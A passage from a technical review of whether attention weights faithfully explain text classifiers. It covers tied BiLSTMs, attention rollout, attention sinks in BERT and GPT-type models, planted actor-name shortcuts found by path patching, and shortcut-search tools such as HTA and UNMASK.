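(δ/n) × (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i, and ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖² is the squared distance between it and the hidden state. A larger δ penalizes the BiLSTM more for moving its hidden states away from the word embeddings. They call this method tying. They can calculate the distance because the hidden states and embeddings in their networks both have 300 entries.

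They also tried adding the embedding directly to the hidden state, concatenating the two, and training the encoder to predict masked words as well as classify the text. The table compares ordinary and tied networks using the tanh scoring formula, with the ordinary network first in each cell. The last column shows the average probability the classifier would give if each hidden state in turn received all the attention. A lower figure is better if accuracy does not fall, because it suggests that fewer neutral words have hidden states that encode the class.

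| Dataset | F1 (%) | Points of F1 lost when weights are shuffled | Average probability from a single hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, 83.5 | 5.0, 18.0 | 0.71, 0.59 |
| IMDb | 88.3, 87.1 | 13.4, 43.3 | 0.63, 0.53 |
| AG News | 95.9, 95.0 | 3.9, 14.6 | 0.89, 0.62 |
| Baseball, hockey | 90.9, 91.4 | 14.1, 43.2 | 0.81, 0.58 |
| Anaemia | 92.4, 91.3 | 22.4, 27.6 | 0.57, 0.53 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the networks depend much more on where their attention fell. On the hockey and baseball messages, the loss from shuffling tripled. The benefit was smaller with the simpler dot-product scoring formula, where the loss on those messages rose from 36.8 points to 42.8.

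In preliminary tests of deeper encoders, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered a tied three-layer classifier's score on the hockey and baseball messages by 30.3 points but did not lower the ordinary one's. Depth may still be a problem for readers, since *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* reports that attention matched human highlighting less well as the number of BiLSTM layers increased, even with training meant to improve the match.

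Tutek and Šnajder did not run a removal test. The nearest evidence comes from Mohankumar and colleagues, who trained LSTM classifiers to keep the hidden states in a text different from one another. One version penalizes similarity between hidden states during training. Another subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones.

On the hockey and baseball messages, the penalty reduced the similarity score from 0.77 to 0.15, while accuracy fell from 93.6 to 91.0 per cent. Across several datasets, zeroing hidden states in order of attention weight changed the predicted label much sooner in LSTMs trained with the penalty than in ordinary LSTMs. Shuffling the attention weights also had a larger effect.

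They also trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words sufficient for an accurate prediction. For the hockey and baseball messages, these words received 88 per cent of the attention after the change, up from 63 per cent, although they made up a smaller share of the text. This is encouraging for finding shortcuts because the network selected words for their usefulness to the classifier, not their meaning.

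On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the text but received 28.6 per cent of the attention in an ordinary LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues' penalty reduced that share of attention to 3.1 per cent, which they count as an improvement because punctuation seems unimportant. But if a classifier did rely on punctuation, a heatmap that gave it little weight would be more plausible and less faithful.

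Tutek and Šnajder's definition of a faithful explanation has the same weakness, because it tests whether attention falls on words that a person would consider relevant to the task. A heatmap that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on "Posting" would fail that test. Their shuffling results don't depend on the definition, but they show only that the network needs its attention weights, not that the highlighted words are the ones it uses.

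Neither remedy guarantees that a clue stays at its own position. Hidden states can differ from one another and still all contain information about the header. Tying penalizes this but doesn't prevent it. With δ at 10, shifting every hidden state by 0.05 in the direction of w adds only 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to the penalty. If w has length 60, that shift raises every position's score by 3, enough to move a probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

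Tutek and Šnajder describe the method as far from foolproof and call for data in which the relevant words are known, which the altered beer reviews would provide. When every article follows the label, a tied network can classify the review without moving the clue, so its attention should be easier to interpret. The versions with one uninformative half would be a harder test, because an article's hidden state has to include information about where the article is in the review, and the penalty makes the BiLSTM less likely to add that information.

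## Transformer classifiers: attention heads, shortcut words and tests by intervention

Most of the classifiers discussed so far compute one set of attention weights for each text. A transformer computes many sets, so anyone who wants to show them in a single heatmap must first decide how to combine them.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually adds special markers, such as one at the start and a separator at the end. Each of its layers contains several attention heads. A head uses learned tables of numbers to turn the hidden state at each position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Leaving out a scaling factor, it then calculates

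αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (exp(qᵢ · k₁) + … + exp(qᵢ · kₙ))

oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

Each attention head uses the familiar softmax and weighted sum, but every position has its own query, so a text of n tokens has n × n weights in each head. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes about 2.4 million weights for a text of 128 tokens, compared with 128 for the attention layer on a BiLSTM.

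The model adds the heads' outputs to the hidden state already at each position. A small network then processes each position separately and passes the results to the next layer. In the upper layers, a hidden state may contain information from the whole text, as it can in a BiLSTM. BERT predicts the label from the final hidden state at the marker before the text. GPT-type models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, usually predict from the last position.

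### Turning many weights into one heatmap

The simplest method takes the last layer's attention weights from BERT's opening [CLS] token and averages them over the heads. Eggen and colleagues averaged over all the layers as well as the heads. Both methods treat the hidden state at a position as if it still described the word there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words.

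Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of information that one position passes to another. It averages the heads in each layer to get a table of weights W, and then calculates

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The table I has a 1 where a position is paired with itself and a 0 everywhere else. It represents the information each position keeps, because each layer adds its output to its input. Multiplying the tables for all the layers gives the share of information that reaches the opening marker from each word, summed over all routes.

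Suppose an email contains "Posting" and "church", and the model has two layers. In the first layer, "church" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Posting" and 0.2 on itself, while the marker attends only to itself. In the second layer, the marker puts 0.9 on "church" and 0.1 on itself. A heatmap of the last layer's weights would highlight "church" and give "Posting" no weight. Rollout gives "church" 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "Posting" 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, so the header word appears in the heatmap. The other 0.55 stays on the marker.

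The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to the marker. It is much slower, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too demanding for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is. They also tested the methods on DistilBERT, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the average rank correlation between the last layer's scores and two other measures of importance: the effect of replacing each word with a placeholder, and gradients.

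| Method | Verb task, replacing words | Verb task, gradients | Film reviews, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Tracing attention through the layers helped considerably on the verb task, but the good results did not carry over to sentiment. On film reviews, all three methods had almost no relationship with the gradients, though low agreement with gradients is weak evidence against a heatmap, as the dispute over Jain and Wallace's correlations showed.

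Rollout also uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the networks that process each position between attention steps. It produces the same heatmap whichever label the model predicts, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) mentions for image models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still applies the method to transformers that predict numbers, but warns that its results describe the spread of attention and do not track the exact hidden states.

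In GPT-type models, rollout also gives early tokens more weight, because every position can attend to the first tokens but only a few can attend to the last ones. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this bias before applying either of their methods to these models. Without the correction, a header at the top of an email could look important merely because it comes first.

### Why separators and first tokens attract attention

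A transformer often puts much of its attention on tokens that contain almost no information. Clark et al. (2019, *What Does BERT Look At?*) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, [SEP]. This token appeared twice in passages of about 128 tokens, so equal weights would have given it about a sixty-fourth of the attention. Many heads in the deepest layers concentrated on full stops and commas.

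Clark and colleagues think a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. One head, for example, attends from the objects of verbs to those verbs, but from most words that aren't nouns it attends to the separator. The separator's own attention went almost entirely to separators, which is evidence against the idea that it collects information about the whole passage. From layer 5 upwards, changing the attention on the separator had little effect on BERT's output.

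This is possible because a head adds up value vectors, and a large weight on a short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each weighted vector:

size of contribution = αᵢⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the hidden state at position j after the head's value and output transformations, and the vertical bars denote length. A separator with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0, over 12 times as much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows with a short derivation that the hidden state changes only slightly if almost all of the attention falls on short vectors.

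In BERT, the separator's vector tended to be shorter when its attention weight was higher (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for other tokens. The special tokens and punctuation contributed much less than their attention weights suggested. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the opposite problem in GPT-2, where some tokens have low attention weights but very long value vectors, so a heatmap would understate their contributions.

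Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were not noticeably lower. An ordinary BERT model may therefore take little information from "a" and "the" even when it attends to them. But they studied BERT before it had been trained for classification. Training on the beer reviews, where articles were the only clue, would strongly favor longer vectors for articles.

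In GPT-type models, most of the attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 405B went to the marker at the start. They also examined one head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

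Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. When they removed the starting marker from Gemma's input and changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other hidden states.

The first position attracts attention partly because it cannot attend to anything else. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to the first one, which receives no information from other tokens through attention. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested this idea in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that gave this token an average attention weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1 per cent to 74 per cent.

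### When attention on a header would be a false alarm

Emails begin with a header, so if a GPT-type classifier is given emails without a starting marker, the first token might always be "From". Kiya and colleagues removed the marker from ordinary Wikipedia text and found that 92 per cent of the attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B still concentrated on the first token, whatever it was, compared with only 3 per cent in Mistral-7B. A heatmap from Llama-3.2-3B would probably highlight "From" even if the classifier had learned to ignore headers, and a developer might conclude that it relied on them.

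Deleting the whole header gives better evidence. If "From" is only a sink, the new first token will attract attention instead, and the predicted probabilities should stay about the same. If the header is a shortcut, deleting it should shift the probabilities away from the label it predicts. Comparing messages from different groups also helps, since a sink attracts attention in every group.

Hiding separators and first tokens from the heatmap would make it look more sensible, but might remove useful evidence. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work showing that sinks in models that process images and text can contain information about the whole input. Vector length isn't a complete solution either, because a long vector may not affect the choice between labels. Finding a shortcut requires measuring how much each token moves the model towards one label or the other.

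### Actor names as planted shortcuts

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* provides such a measure and tests it on shortcuts that the researchers planted. They used software to find actors' names in IMDb reviews, cut each review to two sentences, and replaced some of the names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. In one pair, Morgan Freeman was the "good" actor and Adam Sandler the "bad" one, a choice the researchers describe as arbitrary.

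The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer "A" for negative reviews or "B" for positive ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then tested GPT-2 on about 10,000 new reviews three times, with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. The table gives the percentage that GPT-2 classified correctly, averaged over four models with different actors.

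| Correct label | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified almost all the negative reviews that mentioned the good actor. Accuracy on contradictory reviews still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the reviews and matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

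Unlike the beer reviews with random labels, these reviews still contained real evidence of opinion, just as an email with a header still contains real evidence of its class. The table shows that GPT-2 relied on the names, because only the names differed between versions of the same review.

### Finding the heads that responded

The researchers located the part of GPT-2 responsible by replacing its internal results one at a time, a method called path patching:

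1. Run the model on a positive review that names the bad actor, and record how strongly it favours one label over the other.
2. Replace the name with a neutral one of the same gender and number of tokens, run the model again, and store what every head and every network between the attention steps produces.
3. Return to the original review, substitute one stored result at a time, and measure the change in the model's preference between the labels.

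In the model the researchers examined most closely, heads 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6 had the largest direct effects (the first number is the layer). They call these heads Label Heads. Head 11.2, which had the largest effect, attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output also moved the prediction further. None of the networks between the attention steps had much direct effect, though the one in the first layer supplied information that the Label Heads used.

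To check this account, the researchers put a random name in each review and inserted only the results the bad actor's name had produced along this route. For positive reviews, the bad actor's name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the inserted results lowered it by 11.0. For negative reviews, the name had raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the inserted results raised it by 11.4. The route therefore accounted for 57 to 69 per cent of the effect.

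This is good evidence that attention can respond to a shortcut. However, the response would be hard to see in an ordinary heatmap because only a few heads responded strongly. If one head out of 144 puts half its attention on a name and the rest put none on it, the average weight on that name is about 0.003. Displaying only head 11.2 wouldn't reliably solve this, because the most important heads changed when the researchers trained with other actors' names or changed how often they planted the names.

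When the names were rarer, more parts of the model were involved, and the most important head's attention and output were much the same for planted and random names. A developer could therefore miss a weakly learned shortcut even after finding that head.

### Combining attention with a head's effect on the label

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) uses these findings to score every token:

1. For each head, calculate how far its output at the last position favours one label over the other.
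2. Keep only the heads whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. For each token and each remaining head, multiply the attention weight by the label preference that the head would produce from that token alone.
4. Add up the results for each token.

As a formula, the score of token i is

HTA(i) = Σ aᵢ × D(xᵢW)

The sum runs over the selected heads. For each head, aᵢ is the attention weight from the last position to token i, xᵢ is the hidden state the head receives at token i, and W combines the head's value and output transformations. D scores the result against the model's vectors for the answers "A" and "B" and takes the difference. Each head's contribution splits into an attention weight and a hidden-state score, as in a classifier with a single attention layer.

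If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.6 and a planted name 0.2, an attention heatmap highlights the first token more strongly. If D is 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the name, multiplying each weight by D gives HTA scores of 0.06 and 1.0, so the first token, an attention sink, almost disappears from a heatmap of HTA scores.

The researchers compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the bad actor and once with a random name, and they checked how well each method's scores separated the two kinds of name. They used two measures:

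- The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a planted name scores higher than a random one.
- Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores divided by their typical spread.

HTA and LIME did about equally well on the first measure, and both beat Integrated Gradients. HTA did better on Cohen's d, which makes it easier to set a cut-off for suspicious names without knowing the answers in advance. It also needs only one run of the model per text, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

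The comparison doesn't include attention weights alone, so it doesn't show how much HTA gains from including each head's effect on the label. The researchers also knew which names to score, whereas a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would have to notice the name among all the other highlighted words.

HTA may make this easier because it concentrates its scores on fewer tokens than LIME or Integrated Gradients do. In one review without a planted name, HTA scored the "10" in "Rating: 4/10" far higher than any other token, while LIME's top token was "vampire". Among the top five words in each review, HTA and LIME each found 29 obvious sentiment words in total, and Integrated Gradients found 16.

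Switching off the heads that HTA selected gave stronger evidence that they mattered. A contradictory name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. However, the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. The researchers warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

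HTA has the same problem with mixed information as other attention-based scores. The researchers give the example of a full stop that carries the meaning of the sentence before it. In a GPT-type model, information can pass from a header at the top of an email to every word below it, but not back. HTA might therefore highlight a word in the body that carries information from the header.

### Searching for patterns and removing them

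Ravuru and Srivastava approach the problem without looking inside the classifier. Their system, UNMASK, produces a list of possible shortcuts and tests them one by one:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a short computer program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. The system repairs faulty programs and removes duplicates.
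3. It keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label, and checks the association again on texts it had set aside.
4. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. It runs the removal test described earlier on the patterns that remain. GPT-4o edits the texts, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.

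A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the label by a clear and statistically reliable amount. In the experiments on sentence pairs, the language model proposed 625 patterns and the system kept ten for the final tests.

The largest effect came from sentence pairs with more than two words in common. Removing this pattern lowered the probability of the entailment label (the second sentence follows from the first) by an average of 15.0 percentage points. Removing negative words from the second sentence lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. All six patterns that affected RoBERTa also affected BERT. The other three that affected BERT were combinations such as "and" or "but" in the first sentence with "never" or "always" in the second.

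The pattern most strongly associated with a label in the data failed the test for both classifiers. It combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the pattern as one that neither classifier uses, but the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect. The pattern occurred in only 1 per cent of contradictions, and removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed.

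The system also tested classifiers for toxic comments. Removing frequent uses of "you" lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 39.7 points in one training run, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8. The edits removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so neither figure measures the effect of a single pattern. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to decide whether a confirmed pattern is a fault in the classifier.

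UNMASK can detect shortcuts that no heatmap could display clearly. For example, both BERT and RoBERTa relied on whether the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first, a pattern with no single word to highlight. The change in probability also shows which label the pattern supports and how strongly. However, a heatmap covers every word in a text, while UNMASK can only test patterns that the language model proposes and that a short program can recognise.

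The edits also introduce error. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But removing a word can also change a sentence's style or length, so part of the measured effect may come from those changes rather than the pattern. Deleting an email header is simpler because the message below it can stay unchanged.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers from language models. They found that headings in Markdown, a simple formatting language, were associated with preference in questions about facts. They did not test any model on this data, so the result shows that a formatting clue exists but not that a classifier relies on it.

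### Language models as classifiers in 2026

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) compared an attention-based method with other methods. They trained DistilBERT, BART and two versions of Qwen2.5 to classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. One version of Qwen2.5 has an added classification layer, and the other writes the label as text.

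The researchers used attention, Integrated Gradients or occlusion to choose an important word, deleted it, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Occlusion, a form of leave-one-out scoring that masks each word instead of deleting it, performed best for all four models. The comparison slightly favors occlusion because it chooses words by almost the same test that the researchers used to judge it.

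Chen and Besenk also show that simple deletion can be misleading. When they deleted the word that occlusion ranked highest in film reviews, DistilBERT's label changed in 17.6 per cent of cases. After they discarded edits that had altered the meaning or sounded unnatural, the figure was 1.7 per cent. They had more success when a language model removed or softened the word and kept the sentence natural. Across all models and datasets, 4.6 per cent of these edits changed the label and passed the checks when the best method for ranking words was used, a modest improvement on 3.9 per cent for words chosen at random.

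In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, removing "(AFP)", the abbreviation for a news agency, from a headline about European shares changed the predicted category. They report that the news classifiers, particularly DistilBERT, also relied on "AP" and "Reuters". These tags resemble email headers because, like "NNTP-Posting-Host" in a newsgroup message, they identify the source of an article rather than its subject. In the software data, deleting the word "bug" could change the label even when the rest of the text described an error.

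The news tags are the closest these studies come to testing headers. Occlusion guided the search that found them, and Chen and Besenk do not report how much attention the tags received. The classifiers are also small compared with current language models, with 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 0.4 billion for BART.

### Tools and papers that still present attention as an explanation

Current software still lets developers produce attention heatmaps. InseeFrLab's *Model Explainability*, a guide to a text classification package from a laboratory at the French statistics office, describes two kinds of explanation. Integrated Gradients runs through a tool called Captum, and label attention calculates separate weights for each possible label. The guide averages these weights over the attention heads "for readability" and recommends them for seeing how the model uses different parts of the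 text for each label.

Separate weights for each label avoid one of rollout's limitations but, like other attention weights, can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. The guide also recommends adding ordinary attention layers underneath, which mix information between words before label attention is calculated. In its example of a shortcut, the classifier relies on a place name in a product review, and the guide uses Captum instead of attention for that case.

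Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, treats attention more literally as evidence of what a model relies on. The paper trains GPT-2 with a penalty meant to concentrate the later layers' attention within phrases. In a sentence that begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity", the last token placed 58.4 per cent of its final-layer attention on "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model bases its decision mainly on that phrase.

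The phrase includes the first token of the sentence, which is often an attention sink in GPT-type models. Diederich does not report the weight on "The" separately or test the effect of removing the phrase. Much of the 58.4 per cent could therefore be on a token that contributes almost nothing to the model's output.
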